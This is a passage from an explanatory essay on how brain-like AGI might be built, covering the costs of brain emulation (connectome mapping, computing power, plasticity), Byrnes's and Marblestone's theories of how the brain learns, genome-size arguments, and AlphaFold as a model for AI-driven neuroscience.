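| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Extrapolating from the zebrafish price underestimates the cost of mapping larger brains, because a human brain has about seventeen times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain. Mammalian neurons also have longer, more tangled branches, which take longer to proofread. Proofreading a fly neuron takes about twenty minutes. For one demanding type of mouse neuron, proofreading just the part of the axon near the cell body takes about forty hours, or $400 of labour at $10 an hour.

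*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that Wellcome, the British research foundation, estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to seventeen years. Schons, a lead author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, recalls that the idea seemed absurd to him at the time. He now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million.

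He changed his mind mainly because proofreading had improved. Google's PATHFINDER uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. When the software considers joining two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. Google's researchers report that PATHFINDER makes proofreading 84 times as fast, and Schons puts the new rate at 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would need about 6.7 million hours, which would cost $67 million at $10 an hour. His total is plausible if PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain as it did on the high-quality images in the test.

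The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins to neurons, to make them easier to tell apart. Each neuron makes a combination of these proteins, which software can use to match up its fragments even across a gap. Eighteen markers allow 262,144 combinations, so many neurons in a mouse brain would share one, and the software would also have to use their positions. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a human donor would need the viruses throughout the brain before death. An advanced virus that doctors could inject into a vein reaches just 5–20% of brain cells.

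Even if proofreading were cheap, the brain would still have to be imaged. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would take about four years to scan a mouse brain if they ran continuously. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely mapped at this level of detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole.

A human brain is some 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, so imaging one in ten years would take about 19,000 of these microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion before maintenance. The raw images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025, though compression could shrink them a hundredfold. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion. That is a lot for a scientific project, but governments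 and companies have spent more on other projects.

### Computing power and memory

A more detailed model needs more computing, so any figure depends on a choice of equations. Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale model at around 10¹⁹ operations per second. Their more detailed scenario gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and gives each synapse a supply of transmitter that runs down with use and recovers. The sum, with 170 trillion synapses (published counts vary widely), is:

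- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹
- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

The neurons add only about 2%, so the total rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, so running one brain at normal speed would take about 209,000 H100s.

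AI companies quote much higher speeds for the same chip, but those speeds come from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Brain connections are too sparse and irregular for a simulation to make much use of these circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a comparison with Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 H100s. Colossus could simulate about seven human brains at the advertised speed, but only about half of one at its speed for ordinary arithmetic.

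Memory bandwidth may be the tighter limit. Suppose a program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second and fetches 16 bytes for each update. It must then read about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 reads about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so keeping up would take about nine million chips, most of them doing very little arithmetic.

Programmers can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire a few times a second on average, so almost all of those 10,000 updates are unnecessary. But the data for every synapse must still be stored where the chips can reach it quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 1–3 petabytes. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Newer chips hold more, but memory speed has improved more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues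 cite figures showing that, every two years, processing speed grows about 3-fold, the rate at which chips read memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that compounds to roughly 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two European projects tried to build detailed brain models before the scans existed. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he told a TED audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. His team had no mammalian connectome, so they generated one. They filled a virtual block of rat cortex with 60 types of cell at the densities anatomists had measured, formed connections where branches passed close together, and pruned these until the numbers matched experiments.

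The most important recent version, from 2024, contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex, as did its response to a simulated whisker movement, down to the millisecond. Later modellers of the mouse brain have learned from the project's methods. Still, the model has one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain, and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that it is only "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Two brains with the same statistics can hold different memories, so a model built this way isn't a copy of any brain.

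The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to found, began in 2013 as a ten-year European Union programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known goal was to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus, and the project then changed its leadership and shifted towards building shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, a data platform called EBRAINS and computers with brain-inspired chips, but not a working simulation of a human brain.

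Both projects are good evidence against confident schedules. They are weaker evidence against emulation itself, since neither had the wiring data that emulation requires.

### Simulations as large as a brain

Counted in neurons, computer models have already reached human scale. The last column of this table explains why none of them is an emulation.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring |
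|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Typical patterns from anatomy |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Medical brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Atlases of cells and connections |
| Human brain, CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Medical brain scans |

The Fudan team used brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The scans show roughly how strongly one region connects to another, but not the individual connections, which the program has to make up. The team tuned the model to match recorded brain activity and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but those recordings also combine signals from enormous numbers of cells. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, depending on how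 often its neurons fired, and Schons notes that it simulated only about five minutes of brain activity.

The mouse model has far more detail inside each cell. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers worked on it with the Allen Institute, calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". But according to GeekWire, the researchers built it from Allen Institute databases rather than from a scan of one animal, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse's cortex. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Smaller machines are much slower with this kind of detail. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of part of the rat cortex that needs six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes.

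In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest model so far, using 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Communication accounts for much of the shortfall. The average message carrying spikes between processes was 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes.

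Feng and colleagues also saved memory by having the program regenerate synapses from a fixed rule each time it uses them, instead of storing them. This works because the synapses were invented. A measured connectome has no short formula for regenerating it, so a real emulation would have to store its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms, and these simulations support that conclusion.

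### The frozen-weights problem

Most large brain models leave out long-term plasticity, so their synapses keep the strengths they started with, just as a language model's weights stay fixed after training. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that even the detailed scenario behind the figure of 209,000 chips leaves it out, so the emulation in that scenario could not form new memories.

An emulation with frozen synapses might hold a thought for as long as the relevant neurons kept firing. It could perhaps follow a conversation for a minute before forgetting how it began. This would be worse than ordinary amnesia. Henry Molaison, who could not form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still got better at drawing in a mirror with practice, which the emulation could not do. Language models accomplish a great deal with fixed weights because their input can include a long record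 of the task so far, whereas a brain keeps most of its record in its synapses.

Adding plasticity would probably not take much more computing, but researchers don't know exactly what to add. Hebb's principle is unstable by itself, because a stronger synapse makes two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapse again. In a common refinement, the synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires after. Simple versions of this rule don't match what real synapses do during rapid bursts, so some modellers simulate the flow of calcium that drives the change in strength.

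More scanning won't settle which learning rule is right. The methods sharp enough to show every synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can scan the same brain twice to see what changed. Errors also build up, because each day's learning starts from the synapses as they were the day before, so an emulation could pass a thirty-second test and still go badly wrong within a month.

Schons says any viable emulation must include plasticity. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, making them generic rather than copies of a particular person. This makes the learning rules even more important. A scan of one brain would preserve at least some of what its owner knew, but a composite would probably lose much of it because different people store the same knowledge in different synapses. The composite might have to learn to talk much as a child does. Its builders wouldn't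 need a theory of thought, but they would need an account of how synapses learn that stayed accurate over years of simulated life.

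## The view that only the brain's learning method is needed

Steven Byrnes thinks the learning rules are most of what engineers need from the brain, so nobody would have to scan or copy a brain.

### Tangled mechanisms with simple jobs

Byrnes made this case in 2020 in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He doubts that anyone will fully explain even a worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, partly because of an experiment with electronic circuits. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a form of artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. It had 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the job. It worked through electrical quirks of the particular chip, and it behaved differently on another chip of the same model. Such a circuit is hard to explain, even though a programmer can write a tone detector in a few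 lines of code.

Biological evolution has had far longer to find such tricks. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, also by Byrnes, describes one in nursing mothers. During suckling, certain cells in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists spent decades working out how these cells synchronize, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. In a 2008 model by Gareth Leng's group, the cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as the input end, and it spreads to neighbouring cells. Someone who only wanted the pulses could program a timer instead of reproducing this mechanism.

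Byrnes says the same about the crab and lobster circuit that drives gut movements. He argues that an animal survives by exploiting regularities in its surroundings, so anything a brain circuit does that reliably helps the animal must be explainable by those regularities. People can find that explanation and write ordinary code that does the same job.

He is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which he thinks builds a predictive model of the world and uses it to choose rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the regions that hold instincts. An instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499 would have no simple explanation. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know which human abilities they want to reproduce,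 but nobody can list everything the worm's neurons do.

This argument is incomplete because knowing that the cortex learns is not enough to build a replacement. Any timer can replace a circuit that keeps time, but learning procedures differ enormously in how much data they need and what they can master. Researchers still have to discover the brain's procedure, at Marr's middle level, or invent one that is equally good. Byrnes gives them a reason to ignore most of the biology while they look, which would save a great deal of work, but the search could still be hard.

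### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, meaning that its output is no more useful to the animal than random output until experience improves it. This part includes the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, which together make up about 80% of the brain's volume. It also includes the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which makes up about 10%.

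Under this theory, a newborn is not a blank slate, because genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Similarly, engineers design a language model's architecture before training sets its weights. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour that most people would call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a sense of how its song should sound but has to learn to sing it by trial and error.

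Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. Genes specify it in detail. It handles reflexes that have to work the first time, such as a mouse's urge to run when a dark shape, like a diving bird, grows larger overhead. It also sends rewards to the learning part. Byrnes thinks these rewards are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although the cortex learns in a similar way in both.

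Genes cannot specify in advance everything a person will care about, so the theory has to explain how innate circuits come to respond to learned ideas. For example, if something small and dark scuttles towards a child, the brainstem may trigger a flinch. Byrnes proposes that neurons in the learning part learn to predict such flinches from other brain activity, including the child's concept of a spider. Eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger the prediction, and the innate circuits can respond to it. He calls these learned predictors Thought Assessors, and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

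In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that AGI might need very little of the steering part: curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, perhaps only early in training, along with some signals that help organise the learning part. He thinks engineers could leave out hunger, disgust and even the social instincts, since some sociopaths seem to lack many of the social instincts and are still very capable. Leaving these out would shorten the engineers' task, but the resulting brain-like AGI would lack the social instincts that he believes underlie the desire to behave ethically.

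The evidence for learning from scratch is suggestive. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face or limbs at birth but gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which seem to combine their inputs at random on a small scale. If so, the cells that receive their output must learn to use it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree because they think the cortex comes with specialised abilities built in. Newborns are also hard to study, and researchers have argued for decades about whether a newborn who sticks out its tongue is copying an adult.

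### What fits in a genome

A different kind of argument is based on the size of the human genome. Each base pair in DNA can take one of four forms, so it holds two bits. A list of the adult brain's wiring would have to specify the neuron at the far end of every synapse.

- Genome: 3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 775 megabytes
- Naming one neuron among 86 billion: log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36.3 bits
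- Naming the targets of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36.3 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 770 terabytes

The list is about a million times too big to fit in the genome. The synapse count is consistent with *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, which gives 164 trillion for the neocortex alone, based on the brains of five young men.

More compact encodings reduce the total, but not nearly enough. Many connections are local, and specifying one cell out of 10,000 neighbours takes only 13.3 bits, which brings the total down to about 280 terabytes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *evolution could encode the brain in dna* allows one byte per synapse, half for the choice of neighbour and half for the strength of the connection, which still comes to 100 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives a far larger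 figure, 10²² bits, because it counts one bit for every possible pair of neurons, and nearly all pairs are unconnected.

Genes cannot list the adult brain's wiring synapse by synapse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that genes hold general rules for wiring, which development "uncompresses" into circuits.

The rules need not be simple, because 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of computer code at 40 characters a line. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion cites an estimate that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA. That would still leave space for 1.6 million lines, although the instructions for the rest of the body have to fit there too. If the brain's learning method took even 100,000 lines of interacting rules, neuroscientists could spend a very long time deciphering it.

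Byrnes argues for a tighter limit. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he doubts that the brain's design has more than hundreds or low thousands of separate working parts. One reason to doubt his number is that much of the DNA outside genes controls when and where genes are active, so the brain could have many more rules than genes. A weaker objection is that genes act in combination. Thirty on-off switches could in principle label a billion types of cell, but researchers would only have to explain the thirty switches.

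The size of the genome also doesn't prove that the brain starts out random. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network of about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They labelled each artificial neuron and trained a second network to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. This second network served as the genome, and was 322 times smaller than the first. A network built from it recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a network with random connection strengths and 98% after full training.

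A short set of rules can therefore produce wiring that already works. The human genome would have to compress the brain about a thousand times more than the experiment's 322-fold compression, and recognising digits is an easy task. Still, the experiment shows that a small genome doesn't by itself imply a cortex that learns from scratch, so Byrnes needs his other evidence for that claim.

He also has an argument for the method's simplicity that doesn't rely on counting bits. People invented quantum mechanics with brains that didn't evolve to do anything like it. He can see how a learner might manage this using broad principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, but not how a huge collection of special-purpose tricks would. This is a good reason to think the core of the method is general, though a general method can still have many parts.

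### Marblestone's account

Marblestone runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up scientific projects, and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes the brain in the terms engineers use for artificial neural networks.

| Ingredient | In a language model | In the brain |
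|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A stack of similar layers | Which regions and cell types connect to which |
| Learning rule | Backpropagation | Unknown |
| Starting state | Random weights | Disputed |
| Training signals | Predict the next word, then rewards for good answers | Possibly many, active at different ages |

He suspects that AI researchers have neglected the last row. They tend to use one mathematically simple goal, whereas evolution may have produced separate goals for different parts of the brain at different stages of growth. These goals would fit easily into a genome. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space.

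Songbird research gives the theory some support. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the reward depends on a memory, a comparison and the social setting. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Cells that have to connect to particular partners without learning need distinctive surface molecules, so a large variety of types suggests detailed genetic wiring. A cortex that mainly learns could repeat a few types. The study's catalogue of cell types fits the theory well, but it doesn't show what the cells do.

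Byrnes wants engineers to recover the cortex's learning method and add a few simple drives. This will be harder if Marblestone is right that people learn so much from so little data because of hundreds of specialised rewards. Engineers would then have to decipher much of the steering part, where Byrnes expects the least tidy explanations. They could instead try designing their own rewards, as AI companies already do, and find out by experiment how many they need.

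Marblestone wants to map the entire mouse brain. Researchers would use this connectome to rule out theories, rather than to build an emulation. Backpropagation, for example, sends errors backwards through a network using the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, and neurons have no known way to do this. Theorists have proposed many substitutes that neurons might be able to carry out, and each needs certain feedback connections. A map could show which of those connections exist, whether the fine wiring looks random, and which steering cells send signals to which parts of the cortex. Marblestone complains that these questions are so interdependent that nobody can settle one while the others stay open.

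Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording explain what this sort of understanding would consist of in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about thousands of things in the world, and nobody can summarise them briefly. But anyone who has the code understands the network well enough to train another. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, so the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the adult circuits.

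On this view, neuroscientists who record from adult neurons to find out what each one represents are studying the equivalent of a trained network's weights. The comparison is encouraging, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's learning method from a brain that has already been learning for years, whereas programmers wrote their training code themselves. Many different learning methods could also produce similar weights.

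A programme at Astera, a research organisation that also employs Byrnes, concentrates on architecture. It builds on the work of Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for her studies of how monkeys recognise faces. Marblestone tells Patel that the idea is to design vision systems with certain assumptions built in, such as that surfaces bound objects and that one surface can hide another. Such a system should need less training than one that has to learn these facts from millions of images. This is compatible with learning from scratch in Byrnes's sense, because the system would still have to learn what particular objects look like. It also provides a badly needed test of the general view, because engineers can measure whether a principle taken from the brain greatly reduces the amount of training a machine needs.

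### Is the cortex uniform?

Reverse-engineering the brain would be a much smaller job if every part of the cortex learned in roughly the same way. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, and Byrnes counts about 100 million repeating units. Some older regions have only three layers, but anatomists find gradual transitions between the two kinds. He takes these transitions as a sign that both kinds run versions of one algorithm, because two unrelated algorithms would have no useful intermediate forms.

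Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less sharply than normal. The input a piece of cortex receives evidently shapes much of what it does.

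The thickness of the layers and the shapes of the cells vary across the cortex, and a 2016 study by Matthew Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to settings in an artificial network that make some parts learn faster than others. He may be right, but anatomy alone can't show it, because two patches of tissue could look alike under a microscope and still change their synapses by different rules.

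He says his case does not depend on uniformity, and that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms could still learn from scratch. His definition allows for that, but recovering 50,000 algorithms would be hard, so his optimism depends on a small number of them being enough for AGI. He has some good evidence for this. Infants sometimes recover fully after losing brain tissue, and a few people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum, so general intelligence evidently does not require every part of the design.

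### Could it take twenty innovations?

Evolution proceeds by small changes, and each usually has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's learning method may well be an accumulation of separate improvements. A genome has plenty of room for twenty, for example. If there were that many, researchers might find five, build a mediocre system, and then spend decades finding the other fifteen.

The odds of finding every improvement fall quickly as the number needed grows. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding each one within some period, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 12% chance of finding all twenty. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because finding some improvements should make the rest easier to recognise. AI researchers also already have a few of them. For example, dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward, and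 programmers have used a similar signal for decades in a method called temporal-difference learning.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, Byrnes argues that a brain-like program would look unimpressive until nearly all its parts were in place, because any missing part would hold it back early. Such a program has to work its way up to human understanding by itself, whereas a language model gets a head start by imitating human text. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superhuman ability would take no more than about 30 person-years of work. Once researchers understood the outline, they could look up the remaining details in the existing literature on the brain, which he estimates at 100,000 papers.

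This reply is mostly about what happens after the breakthrough. It makes the last stretch short by placing nearly all the difficulty earlier, and Byrnes concedes that reaching the breakthrough would take a lot of work. His account allows for twenty innovations if most of them come early, but that many are much harder to reconcile with the hope that the whole method is simple.

### Why has nobody found it?

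Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. Byrnes admits that none has led to a program with impressive abilities. If the brain's learning method were simple, one might expect somebody to have found it by now.

Byrnes answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework. He also thinks that many neuroscientists want to know how every circuit works, not just how the brain learns. Marblestone blames poor tools and academic incentives, since a theory that spans the whole brain is hard to turn into a student's next experiment. These explanations are reasonable, but decades of failure are still evidence that the method is hard to find or recognise,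 however short its code may be.

Byrnes's strongest reply is that the cortex exists and works, so there must be something to find. That is true, but a working cortex doesn't show that the missing part is a compact algorithm. It could be a large set of rewards, as Marblestone suspects, or many small improvements.

Among the mathematical examples in his 2020 essay, Byrnes used two open problems to show that simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody can explain. Both have since been solved. One was to find the fifth Busy Beaver number, the most 1s that a Turing machine with five internal states can write on a blank tape before it stops. A group of volunteers proved in 2024 that it is 4,098. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026.

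His argument loses little without these examples. He had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis probably had an explanation, and he said that his speculation about inexplicable programs was not an important part of the argument. The Busy Beaver proof uses a computer to work through an enormous number of machines, which is hardly the kind of explanation he thought was missing. His evidence that brains are opaque comes mainly from circuits such as the one that times the release of milk. If those circuits turn out to be easier to explain than he expected, that would make the brain easier to understand without making brain-like AI harder to build.

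The Riemann proof matters more to *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes used the problem, then still unsolved, to show that an important discovery can take a long time despite a large reward. This one took 167 years. But he also considered the objection that companies would have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars trying, and replied, "Maybe! But not necessarily." AI companies later made a serious effort on famous mathematical problems, and this one was solved. A search for the brain's learning method with the same tools might succeed too, although a proposed proof is much easier to check than a theory of the cortex. If such a search found nothing after years, that would be stronger evidence against a simple method than the failures so far.

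## The view that AI will decode the brain as AlphaFold predicted protein structures

AI might also help decode the brain even if the brain's method is not simple. People who expect this often cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, usually determines the shape. Measuring one shape in a laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the number of proteins with known shapes at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying to predict shapes from sequences for more than 50 years. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold did it for most of the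 proteins in a blind test.

AlphaFold succeeded without a full theory of folding. Physicists understand the forces between atoms, but programs that computed shapes from those forces rarely approached experimental accuracy, and computer scientists had shown that even simplified versions of the problem are probably intractable in the worst case. *Starting at Go* recounts that researchers had begun turning to statistics instead by about 2010. Neuroscientists are in a similar position today. They know a great deal about single neurons but cannot combine that knowledge into an account of thinking. That account may be too complicated for a person to find, but a large model trained on enough recordings might still capture it.

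The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* makes this case, citing protein folding as a precedent. The "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 blog post by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that general methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, argue that evolution has filled nervous systems with so many accidental fixes that people will struggle to reduce them to an interpretable model. They would therefore count a circuit as understood if an AI model could simulate its activity, predict what happens when researchers silence neurons or cut connections, and generate realistic wiring. They also expect maps of real brains to inspire better AI designs.

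This argument is stronger than Byrnes's if the brain's learning method has hundreds of interdependent parts. Engineers could not write such a method as a short program, but a model that learns from data can handle that complexity.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold starts with a protein's sequence and searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. One database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program then lines up the related sequences so that matching positions share a column.

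These columns contain clues about the protein's shape. Two amino acids can be far apart on the chain and still touch once it folds. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. When two columns vary together, the amino acids in those positions are probably in contact.

AlphaFold keeps this information in two tables. One holds the lined-up relatives. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which makes 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids, and these entries come to describe how the two positions relate in space. A stack of 48 network blocks repeatedly updates each table using the other. Some of the updates work on three positions at a time, because distances in a real object have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from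 C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

The last part of the network builds the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them into position. AlphaFold then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is, so biologists know which parts to distrust.

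DeepMind trained the network on protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. It then used the network to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained a new copy on both the measured shapes and the most confident predictions.

The blind test was CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* reports that AlphaFold reached atomic-level accuracy for two-thirds of the proteins that fold as a single unit. AlphaFold was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related proteins to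 compare, or when a protein's shape depended mainly on contact with other proteins.

### What AlphaFold had and neuroscience lacks

AlphaFold's designers had a precise question, a standard archive of known protein structures, a blind contest with a clear score, and evolutionary data that contained much of the information needed to predict a structure. Neuroscientists have some of these advantages for predicting brain activity, but almost none for finding out how the brain learns.

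AlphaFold predicts where each atom in a protein ends up. Its answer is a list of coordinates, so anyone can measure how far a prediction is from the truth. Neuroscientists can ask equally precise questions, such as what a set of neurons will do in the next 30 seconds. But people who want to build AGI need to know what procedure the brain uses to learn, and researchers haven't agreed on what form that answer should take.

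Researchers also lack worked examples. AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of protein sequences paired with their shapes, but nobody has even one set of brain recordings paired with a complete, known learning procedure. Researchers could simulate brains that learn in known ways and train a model to identify the learning procedure from the simulated activity. But the model would probably recognise only procedures similar to those people had already thought of.

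The Protein Data Bank was useful because crystallographers had spent decades standardising how they reported their methods. Neuroscience has no such archive on the scale it needs, according to The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together*. For example, only some laboratories correct for a small voltage that arises where the fluid in a recording pipette meets the fluid around a cell, and many papers don't mention whether they did. This voltage shifts measurements by 10 to 15 millivolts. Because the channels that produce spikes open only within narrow ranges of voltage, a model built from uncorrected measurements can be consistently wrong about when a neuron will fire.

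Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues used thousands of published reports to estimate how experimental methods had affected measurements of neurons. They found that much of the apparent variation between neurons came from differences between laboratories. When they took the methods into account, they could assign new recordings to standard types of neuron with 81% accuracy, up from 48%.

Some AI researchers expect large enough models to overcome this problem, as language models learned to handle messy web data. The Transmitter's essay, by the founder of a company that develops data standards, accepts that this can work when scientists have recorded their methods and different laboratories have studied some of the same things. If one laboratory records only young mice at one temperature and another records only old mice at a different temperature, no model can determine from those data whether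 age or temperature caused a difference in the results.

Neuroscience's prediction contests come closest to matching the conditions AlphaFold had. The 2025 Algonauts challenge, to predict the brain activity of people watching films, attracted 263 teams. ZAPBench, the zebrafish forecasting test, also has a clear score, but it isn't blind like CASP because its test recordings are public. Brains also behave a little differently each time, and nobody knows how much error even a perfect model would have on ZAPBench. A team with a mediocre score therefore can't tell how much of its error is due to chance.

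The evolutionary data may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Each surviving relative of a protein gives evidence of which changes the protein's shape can tolerate, and sequencing machines have made this evidence cheap to collect. But genomes contain only general rules for wiring a brain, and nothing that an individual has learned.

Different animals provide a partial substitute. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes patterns of activity across many neurons that look similar in different animals performing the same task, so a model can learn from many animals at once. However, these shared patterns do not indicate a learning rule the way two alignment columns changing together indicate a contact.

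Research in cell biology suggests that plentiful data don't guarantee a success like AlphaFold's. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models that predict how gene activity in a cell changes after researchers alter one or two genes. None of them beat simple baselines. For pairs of genes, one baseline added the effects of altering each gene alone. A later paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), disputed this finding and attributed it to the way the models had been scored. Protein researchers, by contrast, had settled most of their arguments about scoring before AlphaFold entered the contest.

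### The final shape and the folding process

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain, but not the series of intermediate shapes the chain passes through as it folds. Jumper and colleagues describe their achievement as solving the structure-prediction part of the folding problem.

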